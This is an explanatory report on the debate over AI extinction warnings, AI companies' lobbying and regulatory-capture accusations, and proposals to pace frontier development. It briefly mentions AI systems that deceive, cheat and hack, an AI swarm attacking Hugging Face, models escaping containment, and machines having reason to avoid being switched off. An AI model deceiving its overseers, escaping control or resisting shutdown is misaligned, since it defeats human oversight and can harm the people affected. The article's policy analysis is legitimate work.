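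Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI, said he left Google in 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers without considering the effect on the company, which he thought had acted responsibly. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, repeated his warning of extinction in May 2026, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. Neither man is completely disinterested. Their warnings have made both far more famous outside their field, and Bengio runs a nonprofit that relies on donations to build safer AI. But each could have earned much more by joining the companies he criticises.

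The two of them headed the list of signatories to the 2023 statement on extinction. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reports that most signatories were academics and businesspeople, many of them from companies such as Google and Microsoft. The list also included a former president of Estonia and the singer Grimes. Some signatories had a stake in AI companies, but self-interest can't easily explain the other signatures.

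Sincerity is harder to judge in people who stayed and grew rich. Albergotti, who has listened to corporate spin for years, thinks that Amodei and Clark "aren't faking it". In a reply to the critic Nathan Calvin, which Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei defended himself by listing decisions that cost Anthropic money, including delaying the release of a model called Mythos, refusing to sell to companies based in China and clashing with the Department of War. Calvin's own list included $500 billion in deals for computing power and the company's retreat from a promise to slow down unilaterally if it could not show that its models were safe. Amodei concedes that people can suggest an ulterior motive for everything on his list. The same is true of almost any decision a company makes, so the arguments and the incidents are better evidence about the danger than Amodei's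 character.

### People who gain by dismissing the danger

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said in September 2026 that the idea of humanity being gone within a decade was "completely false". Whiteside reports in *How Jensen Huang sees AI safety, innovation* that he also called such messages "irresponsible" and "not grounded in fact". Nvidia's shares fell when Amodei proposed slowing down. If the accusers discount Amodei's warning because he owns shares, they should discount Huang's reassurance for the same reason. With the invented numbers, Huang's dismissal lowers a belief of 10 percent to about 7 percent, while the same words from someone with nothing at stake would lower it to about 1 percent.

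Venture capitalists who have invested in AI start-ups, such as Andreessen, deserve the same treatment, and so do officials who hold AI investments. The tobacco and energy executives whom Swoboda and colleagues mention played risks down, which is a reason to suspect Huang's motive more than Amodei's. But fear may be better for business in AI than it was in tobacco.

Huang may still be right. He also says that existing laws can regulate AI and that lawmakers should add new ones only once a gap is clear. Readers can check this legal argument without knowing anyone's financial interests.

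### The worried turn on Anthropic

Many of the people who issue these warnings have publicly criticised Anthropic, which you would not expect if the warnings were a sales campaign for the company. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's flotation, they published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses the company of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public. The statement says Anthropic warns that AI able to improve itself could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". It also says the company has weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for "self-serving regulation", and concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

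The Center for AI Safety, which had collected Amodei's signature for the extinction statement three years earlier, also led this effort, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The center's own press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), says only that the center "joined" the coalition. At least 80 prominent people had signed at the launch, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026), and more than 1,000 had signed within a week. One of them, the physicist Max Tegmark, accused Anthropic's leaders of warning about self-improving AI in public while boasting to investors that it gave them a competitive advantage.

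So the center believes both that extinction is a real danger and that Anthropic exploits the fear of it. People who make the motive claim tend to overlook this combination. Like David Sacks a year earlier, the center also accuses the company of seeking rules that serve its own interests.

The signatories don't agree on much else. They include Nate Soares, who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, and Guillaume Verdon, an accelerationist better known online as Beff Jezos. Pinker and Émile Torres, a philosopher who campaigns against the ideologies of Silicon Valley, also signed. *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic* (Dellinger, 2026) attributes this range of signatories partly to vague wording. The statement's opening sentence describes Anthropic's warning without endorsing it, so people who think the warning is nonsense can still sign. The statement is therefore poor evidence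 that the danger is real, but good evidence that the people who fear it do not work for a single company's benefit.

Some signatories have interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin runs another AI company, and Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which depends on open models. The worried groups had criticised Anthropic long before it had shares to sell. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reports that when the Future of Life Institute graded AI companies on their plans for existential safety in the summer of 2025, Anthropic got a D and no company scored higher.

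Even people who accept that Anthropic's staff are sincere may think the company does harm. In a debate that Albergotti describes, the commentator Liron Shapira said its employees are genuinely concerned. But by building AI anyway, he said, they make the problem look solvable and give everyone else permission to build it. The usual defence is that if Anthropic stopped, less careful rivals would take the lead.

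### Surveys of researchers

Surveys reach many people who have no company to promote. The largest is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, which surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. In late 2023, it gave different respondents one of three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The table below also includes the 2024 survey of conference authors that Alexander cites.

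In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had experts on global risks argue for months with superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting political and economic events. The institute counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people survived.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Chance that future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% |
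| 661 AI researchers, 2023 | The same, through human inability to control advanced AI | 10% |
| 655 AI researchers, 2023 | Chance that AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% |
| 1,580 AI researchers, 2024 | Chance of extinction or something similarly permanent and severe | at least 10% |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | Chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| 89 superforecasters, 2022 | Chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |

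The 2023 answers are inconsistent. The median probability given for extinction through loss of control of AI was twice the median for extinction from AI advances of any kind, which is impossible because the second includes the first. The researchers' answers about timing were just as inconsistent. They expected an even chance by 2047 that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, but not until 2116 that machines could take over every occupation. Only about 15 percent of the people Grace and colleagues contacted took part, so worried researchers may have been overrepresented here too.

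The wording also combines extinction with disempowerment, so someone who fears a permanent dictatorship run by machines will give a higher figure than if asked only about extinction. This may explain part of the gap between the researchers and the superforecasters.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to all such numbers. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of past crashes, and astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid strike because they understand orbits. Nobody has either kind of knowledge about extinction by AI, so they think governments shouldn't base costly policies on the estimates. They are right that the difference between 5 and 10 percent means very little here. But a government that does nothing is also relying on a guess that the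 risk is too small to act on.

The superforecasters' low figure is also open to doubt. The institute later checked the tournament's shorter-term predictions and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6 percent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The superforecasters may still be right that AI won't kill everyone, but their record on political events is a poor guide to how well they forecast AI.

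Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found one group that saw AI as a controllable tool and another that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Although 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that a machine with almost any goal has reason to avoid being switched off. The least worried experts knew the least about such ideas. Field suggests that clearer explanations would help, but these experts may know little because people who consider a danger far-fetched seldom read about it.

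## Which rules AI companies have supported and opposed

If large AI companies spread fear in order to get regulation, they should be lobbying for it. Since 2022 they have taken positions on a European law, several state bills and repeated attempts to write a federal law. OpenAI, Google and Meta spent much of that time trying to weaken or stop these rules. Anthropic has supported more of them, and its record is harder to judge.

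### What would count as capture

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), thought that people allege capture much more often than they prove it. They asked an accuser to define the public interest and defend that definition, and then to show that a rule departs from it, that the industry worked for the departure, and that the industry gains from it. By this test, a company's support for a rule is not enough to show capture.

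Firms can gain from weak rules as well as from strict ones. The airlines in Stigler's example profited because a regulator kept new competitors out. Carpenter uses the term "corrosive capture" for cases in which firms make regulation less strict than the public interest requires. Sacks and Andreessen accuse AI companies of wanting rules that keep competitors out, while the critical scholars worry more that companies will weaken regulation.

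*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), by Kevin Wei and three colleagues, reports interviews with 17 specialists in AI policy. They mainly feared that the industry would get no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that served some goals at the expense of others. Among the ways the industry influences policy, fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, which means influencing the questions officials consider at all, thirteen mentioned open advocacy, and ten mentioned influence over academics. These were opinions, and most of the bills relevant here came later, so the study is more useful for suggesting where to look for industry influence than as proof of regulatory capture.

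### The record by company

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that make general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice explains how to meet them. California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required outside audits and a way to shut a model down, according to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*. Its author, Scott Wiener, then wrote the milder SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety policies, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers (The Decoder, *Anthropic supports California's AI law*). New York's RAISE Act has similar duties. The version the legislature first passed would also have barred the release of models that pose certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, becoming the first state to require annual outside audits. WTOP News'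 *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) compares the three laws.

The companies have also fought over preemption, a federal law's power to override state laws on the same subject. For the years up to 2025, the table below relies on the Future of Life Institute's *Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) and on *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025), a post that summarises a public database of company positions.

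| Company | EU AI Act | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Preemption | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No recorded position; signed the code | Asked for changes, then gave cautious support | Endorsed | Clark criticised it; Amodei later said Anthropic helped pass it | Opposed in 2025; included in its own draft bill in 2026 | Supported SB 315; proposed a federal testing law |
| OpenAI | Lobbied to weaken it; signed the code | Opposed | Sources disagree: no public stance, or opposed | No recorded position | Supported | Supported SB 315; proposed evaluators who can't block a model |
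| Google | Opposed strict duties for general models; signed the code | Opposed | A trade group opposed it | Trade groups opposed it | Supported | A trade group opposed SB 315 |
| Meta | Lobbied to limit it; refused to sign the code | Opposed | Called it a step in the right direction after it passed | Trade groups opposed it | Supported | Signed a letter defending open models |
| xAI | No recorded position; signed only the code's safety chapter | Musk supported it | No recorded position | No recorded position | No recorded position | Sued over Colorado's AI law |

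Sacks's charge fits most of these companies badly. SB 1047 was a good opportunity for any company that wanted regulation to crush its smaller rivals, but OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. In a letter quoted by LAist, Google told legislators that the bill would make California one of the "world's least favorable jurisdictions". Andreessen Horowitz, which speaks for start-ups and has led the accusations that these companies want regulation for their own gain, also lobbied against the bill.

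Large AI companies' opposition to SB 1047 doesn't completely rule out that they want regulation for their own benefit. Like Yandle's bootleggers, who wanted bars closed only on Sundays, a large AI company might welcome light paperwork requirements but fight a bill that could make it pay for a disaster. SB 1047 included such liability, and the Carnegie Endowment notes that the bill's successors in California and New York dropped it.

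Illinois is a better test, because OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315 throughout, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of state government relations, said that the leading firms already do much of what the law requires. An article reposted by SoylentNews suggested that the two companies might therefore benefit from duties that smaller firms would find harder to meet. But the law applies only to developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train models with massive computing power. The companies it is most likely to put at a disadvantage are other giants that do less testing, which may be why the trade group Chamber of Progress, whose members include Google and Apple, opposed the bill.

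WIRED says a few well-funded start-ups could soon cross the threshold of half a billion dollars in revenue. A start-up that size can afford an auditor, so the rule is unlikely to shield large companies from competition.

It is also hard to show that the law departs from the public interest. It passed the Illinois House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5. Lawmakers did make changes that suited the industry. They clarified how auditors should protect a company's secrets, partly in response to Anthropic's concerns, and stated that private citizens can't sue under the law. When Governor JB Pritzker signed it, he accused politicians in Washington of being "captive to special interests" that profit from having no regulation.

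Smaller companies lobby too. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French AI company Mistral, says large firms use exaggerated fears to win regulations that lock out smaller competitors, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Mistral had helped persuade the French government to oppose the AI Act. Mistral may have been right about the Act, but its complaint about other companies' lobbying deserves the same scrutiny as their warnings about AI.

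### What companies say in public and in private

Critics' favourite example of a company asking for regulation is Altman's Senate testimony of May 2023, in which he proposed a licensing agency. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had sent European officials a paper arguing against strict rules for its own main product. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," the company wrote. Billy Perrigo revealed the paper in *Time* in June 2023. OpenAI wanted strict duties to apply only when someone adapted a general model for a risky use, such as screening job applicants. This is close to Ng's view that a government should regulate the car and not the motor. It is a legitimate position, but few people who watched Altman's testimony would have guessed that OpenAI held it.

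By 2025 Altman's public position had moved closer to the private one. He told Congress that requiring government approval for AI models would be "disastrous" for American leadership, according to the Future of Life Institute's index. While California was considering SB 53, OpenAI wrote to Newsom asking the state to "harmonize" its rules with federal and global ones. The institute recorded OpenAI as having no public stance on the bill, while *AI companies' policy advocacy* counted the letter as opposition. After SB 53 became law, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat the company as compliant because it had signed the European code.

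A company can oppose a bill through a trade group without putting its own name to the objection. *Lobbying on AI safety regulations* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) describes how Meta fought the RAISE Act through at least three such groups. Tech:NYC, which Meta co-founded, warned that the law might restrict innovation. The AI Alliance wrote to state leaders, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association asked the governor to veto the bill. A member company doesn't necessarily agree with everything its trade group does, and outsiders can rarely find out which members pushed for a position.

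The institute concluded in July 2026 that reassuring talk about safety at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI often differed from the companies' commercial conduct and lobbying. *AI companies' policy advocacy* reports an impression that companies oppose regulation even more in private than in public. Both sources favor more regulation, and the second offers an impression rather than documentary evidence. The paper that *Time* published is documentary evidence, and it points to the same conclusion.

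The companies' warnings could still be cynical. A company might frighten the public while lobbying against strict laws, hoping to get a weak law that reassures everybody. Stoller suspects something like this. His version fits the record better than the theory that OpenAI, Google and Meta want heavy regulation, but it still needs evidence that the companies chose to frighten people for that purpose.

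### The fight over state laws

Most of the industry's effort in Washington has gone into blocking state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. By August, OpenAI, Meta and Google were pressing the White House and Congress to try again to block them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025). In December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

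The companies' main argument is that fifty sets of rules cost more than one. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports CCIA's estimate that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that CCIA's economist expects from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate depends almost entirely on his assumptions.

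A single standard can be strict or lax, and most companies have said little about how strict a standard they would accept. The most serious federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It would require developers of the largest models to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and submit to outside audits. A few days later Trahan's office collected praise for the bill in *What They're Saying*, which quotes legal scholars, safety groups and researchers but no AI developers. This proves nothing about any one company, since the office chose whom to quote, but a developer eager for federal regulation could easily have endorsed the bill.

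OpenAI has also sought uniform rules through what it calls "reverse federalism", asking states to copy one another's laws so that companies get a common standard without waiting for Congress. According to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic wants each new state law to be stronger than the last. Terms.Law (2026) treats the two strategies as rational bets by companies in different market positions.

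### Anthropic's framework of June 2026

Until 2026 Anthropic had mostly supported laws that make companies disclose information. In June Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that this was no longer enough. He compared frontier models to aircraft, which have to pass tests before they carry passengers, and said the government should be able to block a model that failed. He attributed the change to Mythos, an Anthropic model that was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting security flaws. A less generous explanation is that Anthropic now led the industry and could expect to pass the tests.

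The company published the details in its Advanced AI Framework (2026). The framework would cover developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations (ten trillion trillion) and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The FRONTIER Act sets its computing threshold ten times higher, at 10<sup>26</sup>. Covered companies would test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a risk report at least every six months and let an independent evaluator see an unredacted version.

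A new laboratory that has no customers yet but spends $1.5 billion a year on research would have to comply, while a start-up with $50 million in revenue and a small research budget would not. The framework would therefore cover the next rival to approach the frontier, and Sacks would need to show that it harms companies like this one. But if compliance cost $10 million, as in the invented example earlier, it would take less than 1 percent of the laboratory's research budget. A delay in getting permission to release a model could hurt much more. Anthropic proposes that an agency treat models with the same capabilities alike and that companies be able to challenge its decisions quickly in court.

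Developers of open models have better grounds for suspicion. The framework would require covered companies to protect their weights from theft, which makes little sense for a company that gives its weights away. In extreme cases, the agency could also order a company to restrict access to a model already in use, which is impossible once the weights are published. Anthropic also wants official channels for reporting "distillation", which means training a model on the answers of a competitor's model. It has accused Chinese firms of copying Claude this way. Amodei says distillation is not a major commercial threat to Anthropic, but this proposal comes closer than any other in the framework to asking the government to help with a private dispute.

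Anthropic also supports US limits on selling advanced chips to China. These limits raise Chinese rivals' costs at no direct cost to Anthropic, so they meet the economists' test for a rule that could shut out competitors. Amodei replies that his position has caused trouble with industry partners the company depends on. He defends the limits on national security grounds, and whether they serve the public interest depends more on China than on Anthropic.

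OpenAI published a federal proposal eight days before Anthropic published its own. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that evaluators under OpenAI's proposal would have no power to block a model.

### The leaked draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had been quietly showing members of Congress a bill of its own. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* and Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* describe its terms. The following table compares those terms with the June framework and the FRONTIER Act as introduced.

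| | Anthropic's framework (June) | FRONTIER Act (July) | Anthropic's draft bill (October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could stop a model | An agency, directly or through a court | The government, with an emergency shutdown power | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asked |
| Danger required | Significant risk of catastrophe; failures in testing could also lead to a ban | An imminent threat, for the emergency power | Foreseeable and imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage or over 50 deaths or serious injuries |
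| Evaluators | Independent, possibly with a licence | Independent verification organisations | Registered with the government; companies could pay them |
| State laws | Override them only for a federal law as strong as the framework | No new state duties on risk disclosure, audits or incident reports | Override state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports |

Anthropic said in June that Congress should leave state laws alone unless it passed something at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, pointed out that Anthropic's leaked draft bill was weaker than the framework and in places weaker than existing state law. He said the draft shouldn't have overridden any state law by Anthropic's own standard. His remarks appear in Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and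 Troubling*.

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, was angriest about the limits on stopping a model. The draft bill would prevent states from suspending a model even to protect their citizens from an imminent catastrophe. A federal court would have to consider the harm an order might do to the developer, and the official asking for the order would have to show that nothing else would work. Calvin concluded that the bill would leave people less protected than they already are.

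The legal scholar Charlie Bullock, of LawAI, was less critical, calling the bill "pretty reasonable" and crediting Anthropic with proposing more than other frontier companies had, although he too found the bill weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He suggested that its shutdown power may be weak because a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse a strong one. Anthropic had reason to worry about this. After the dispute over its military contract, the Trump administration also forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June.

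Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied to the critics in a post that *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* reproduces. He said that the draft put the June ideas into legal language and didn't include everything the company wanted. He also said that the damage thresholds came from California law, and that some members of Congress had deep reservations about any bill that didn't limit regulation by either the states or the federal government. Anthropic, he said, would rewrite the text to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. He noted that the draft improved on earlier proposals by letting a court stop a company from using a dangerous model internally as well as from releasing it. Mowshowitz disliked nearly everything else in the reply but agreed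 that this mattered.

The thresholds remain a problem. The attack on Hugging Face didn't kill 50 people or cause a billion dollars in damage, so it would not have been serious enough for a court to stop the models responsible.

In his reply to Calvin, Amodei listed Anthropic's costly decisions and said the company had argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one California passed, at a time when supporting regulation was politically dangerous. He added that his call for a power to block models had drawn intense attacks. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the draft bill better.

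The draft is the best evidence that Anthropic has sought rules that serve Anthropic. The company wrote the text, which would protect it from both hostile states and a hostile president. Whether the bill departs from the public interest depends partly on whom you trust with the power to stop a model. If Calvin is right, though, the bill would make regulation too easy on all the frontier companies, including Anthropic's rivals, and would do little to keep start-ups out. Congress hasn't adopted it.

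### The White House accord

Trump preferred a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump now wants the government to use the term "super intelligence" for AI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes the accord's four layers of control.

- The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems.
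- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
- An independent committee of the company's board oversees the whole arrangement and receives the reports.

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed. The heads of Microsoft, AMD and Palantir attended the meeting but didn't sign. Nvidia's head, Huang, had dismissed talk of extinction that same month, and Meta's former president of global affairs had compared such talk to a moral panic. Signing didn't commit either company to the view that AI might cause extinction, since a firm can want to stop its software from hacking people without believing that.

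No court can enforce the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", and each company chooses its own internal team and board committee. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) quotes Amodei, who told reporters the accord was only "a start", and Sacks, who wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to write industry standards, which might later become law.

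Regulatory capture could happen in those meetings, where the largest companies are drafting possible future rules. No start-up is among the signatories, and so far the rules carry no penalties. Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture a year earlier, welcomed the arrangement.

### Election money and lobbying

Federal disclosures for 2025 show that Meta spent about $26 million on lobbying, and OpenAI and Anthropic about $3 million each. These totals cover everything from child safety to defence contracts, so it is hard to tell from them which AI rules the companies were lobbying for or against.

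Campaign money is easier to interpret. In August 2025 opponents of strict AI regulation announced Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). It claimed to have more than $100 million. Andreessen Horowitz backed it, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, were involved. The network's first announced target was Bores, who was running for Congress. Meta set up two super PACs of its own about the same time.

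On the other side, Anthropic announced in February 2026 a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Amodei also promised "substantial financial backing" for the June proposals. Meta put $65 million into the midterm elections but later took back $25 million, according to a reporter quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. The remaining $40 million was twice Anthropic's announced gift.

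| Donor or group | Amount | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Over $100 million announced | Fewer and lighter AI rules |
| Meta | $65 million, of which it withdrew $25 million | Fewer and lighter AI rules |
| Anthropic, to Public First Action | $20 million announced | More AI safeguards |

If the large companies as a group wanted strict regulation, they would probably fund candidates who promise it, but only Anthropic clearly did. Brockman's involvement is especially strong evidence against the idea that OpenAI wants regulation to drive its rivals out of business, though he and Lehane may not speak for everyone there, and the company did support SB 315.

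The opponents of regulation gained little from their spending. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and more than half of voters said in an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres were a major factor in their choice, according to Lau and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

### Who would check the companies

Nearly every proposal depends on outside evaluators, who could be captured even if the law were sound. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* accuses Amodei of favouring evaluators with ties to his company, Anthropic. Its main example is METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do and that investigated the attack on Hugging Face. The magazine says METR gets part of its money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation co-founded by Holden Karnofsky, the early advocate of tool AI. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president,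 Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister.

METR says it takes no money from AI companies. That addresses direct payment but not friendships, shared beliefs or shared donors. AI safety is a small field, and many of the people qualified to test a frontier model have worked or studied with someone at Anthropic. But the connection the magazine describes is through a donor's co-founder, and the magazine gives no example of METR softening a finding. In the autumn, METR agreed with one of Anthropic's risk reports that the risk was low, but it also questioned the methods behind the report, a criticism that an evaluator anxious to please the company could have withheld.

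The American Conservative's other example seems more serious. It reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator and will pay it $1 billion over five years. Accenture could lose that income, $200 million a year, if Anthropic disliked its reports. Anthropic says in its own framework that an evaluator should have no financial interest in the developer, and it is hard to see how a contract of that size meets the standard.

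Auditors of ordinary companies have the same problem, because the firms they audit also pay them. Governments deal with it by licensing auditors and punishing those who sign false accounts. Anthropic's draft bill would have registered evaluators but not licensed them, and Bullock warned that without licences they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The June framework had better ideas, such as paying evaluators from a common fund and assigning the best of them to companies at random. Companies then couldn't choose their own evaluators, including any with family ties to their executives.

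### Records that would settle the question

The most useful records would be the drafts and comments that companies send to lawmakers. *Time* got OpenAI's paper through a freedom of information request in Europe. Congress is exempt from the American equivalent, so the public learned about Anthropic's bill only because somebody leaked it. If companies had to publish the amendments they ask for, anyone could compare the text before and after and see whose burden had changed. Trade groups would also have to disclose which members asked for each position, because companies would otherwise send their requests through these groups.

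Carpenter and Moss's test also requires intent, which internal messages could show. Democratic committee chairs have promised many investigations of technology companies when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and a subpoena could reveal whether executives discussed using safety rules against a competitor. Evaluators' contracts would show who can dismiss the evaluators and who decides what they may publish.

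The state laws will produce evidence about whether large AI companies gain from regulation. Once Illinois's audits begin, economists can find out what they cost companies of different sizes, whether investors avoid firms near the $500 million threshold, and whether any new company reaches the frontier. If new companies disappear while the large ones pass their audits easily, Sacks will have a much stronger case than he does now.

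The FRONTIER Act may provide an earlier test. In November Trahan proposed changing it to override only weaker state laws. Companies that want uniform rules can reasonably object, because the stricter states' laws would still differ. They could offer to raise the federal standard to match the strictest state's in exchange for a single set of national rules. A company that also opposed that offer would be asking for weaker rules, even if it said it wanted consistency.

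## Why companies that warn do not slow down alone

If the people who build AI think it could kill everyone, they could stop building it. Coxon left Anthropic over that fear, and the company kept building AI. Three days after his posts spread, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which sets out what Anthropic would do alone and what it would do only if others joined in. Sacks replied the next day that the company didn't need anyone's permission to slow down.

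### Amodei's three steps

Amodei writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach anyone how to control stronger ones. It would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 models could deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers could study the real problem. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. But he fears that in 6 to 12 months, a swarm as badly behaved as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that he never explains how he got that forecast from an incident in a test with the safeguards switched off.

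The first step of his plan is to put outside evaluators inside each frontier company. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), the evaluators would get desks, badges and company laptops, and could publish their conclusions without Anthropic's approval. The company could remove sensitive information, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. Infobae calls this a serious measure but points out that allowing outside scrutiny is different from slowing down.

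In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. CzechCrunch's *Schopnosti AI začaly děsit i šéfy firem, které ji vyvíjí* describes one such limit, a checkpoint tied to what a model can do. Once a model could escape ordinary containment, for example, its maker would have to get it certified before going further. Amodei wants the US government to grant an antitrust waiver so that competitors can discuss such limits. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a pacing agreement could look like a deal between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation under the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, and existing protections for joint research cover it only in part.

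The third step is agreement with authoritarian states, above all China. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* lists four levels of ambition, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. One level is a speed limit on AI that improves itself, which Amodei compares to the SALT treaties that capped American and Soviet missiles. The article objects that satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering ordinary questions.

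Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed the plan within two days. The New Indian Express observes that none of them named a rate of progress, so the endorsements committed them to nothing. It adds that a month earlier, the heads of Meta, Nvidia and Musk's company had called Trump and stopped a proposal for an industry self-regulator.

### "Go ahead"

Sacks, who by then chaired the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, replied on X on 13 September (reproduced in Townhall, 2026). "You guys are the frontier," he told Amodei and Altman. He said their two companies had a duopoly on the best AI and that, by their own account, their lead was growing. He said he supported their decision to be responsible if their unreleased models were frightening enough to justify slowing down.

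He rejected the companies' conditions for slowing down. He told them to stop pretending that they needed to suspend antitrust law, replace product liability with regulatory approval, or have evaluators police competitors who weren't at the frontier. He also thought that slowing down was good business. A product that enabled a truly damaging cyberattack would expose its maker to enormous lawsuits, and after the attack on Hugging Face, customers would gladly accept a less powerful product if it was more predictable. He wrote that it would look like blackmail if the companies demanded their preferred rules in exchange for slowing down.

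This argument is stronger than Trump's because it would hold even if the danger were real. Sacks says he doesn't know what the companies see in their laboratories.

Sacks writes that if Amodei and Altman want to avoid superintelligence, their simplest course is to make a pact against it. But antitrust law exists to stop exactly this kind of deal, in which two companies with a duopoly agree to hold back their best product. Each company could still slow down without an agreement. Altman wrote the same day that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work on safety, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. So the dispute is about what happens to a company that slows down while its rival is free to race.

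### The choice as a game

Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI each decide whether to slow down or race. The invented numbers below show how good each result is for Anthropic, counting both profit and safety. OpenAI's numbers are the same with the names swapped.

| | OpenAI slows | OpenAI races |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic slows | 3 | 0 |
| Anthropic races | 4 | 2 |

Suppose that if OpenAI slows, Anthropic gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by slowing, and that if OpenAI races, Anthropic gets 2 by racing and 0 by slowing. Anthropic does better by racing in either case. The same is true for OpenAI, so both race and get 2, although both would have preferred the 3 from slowing together. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A company in this position can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still race.

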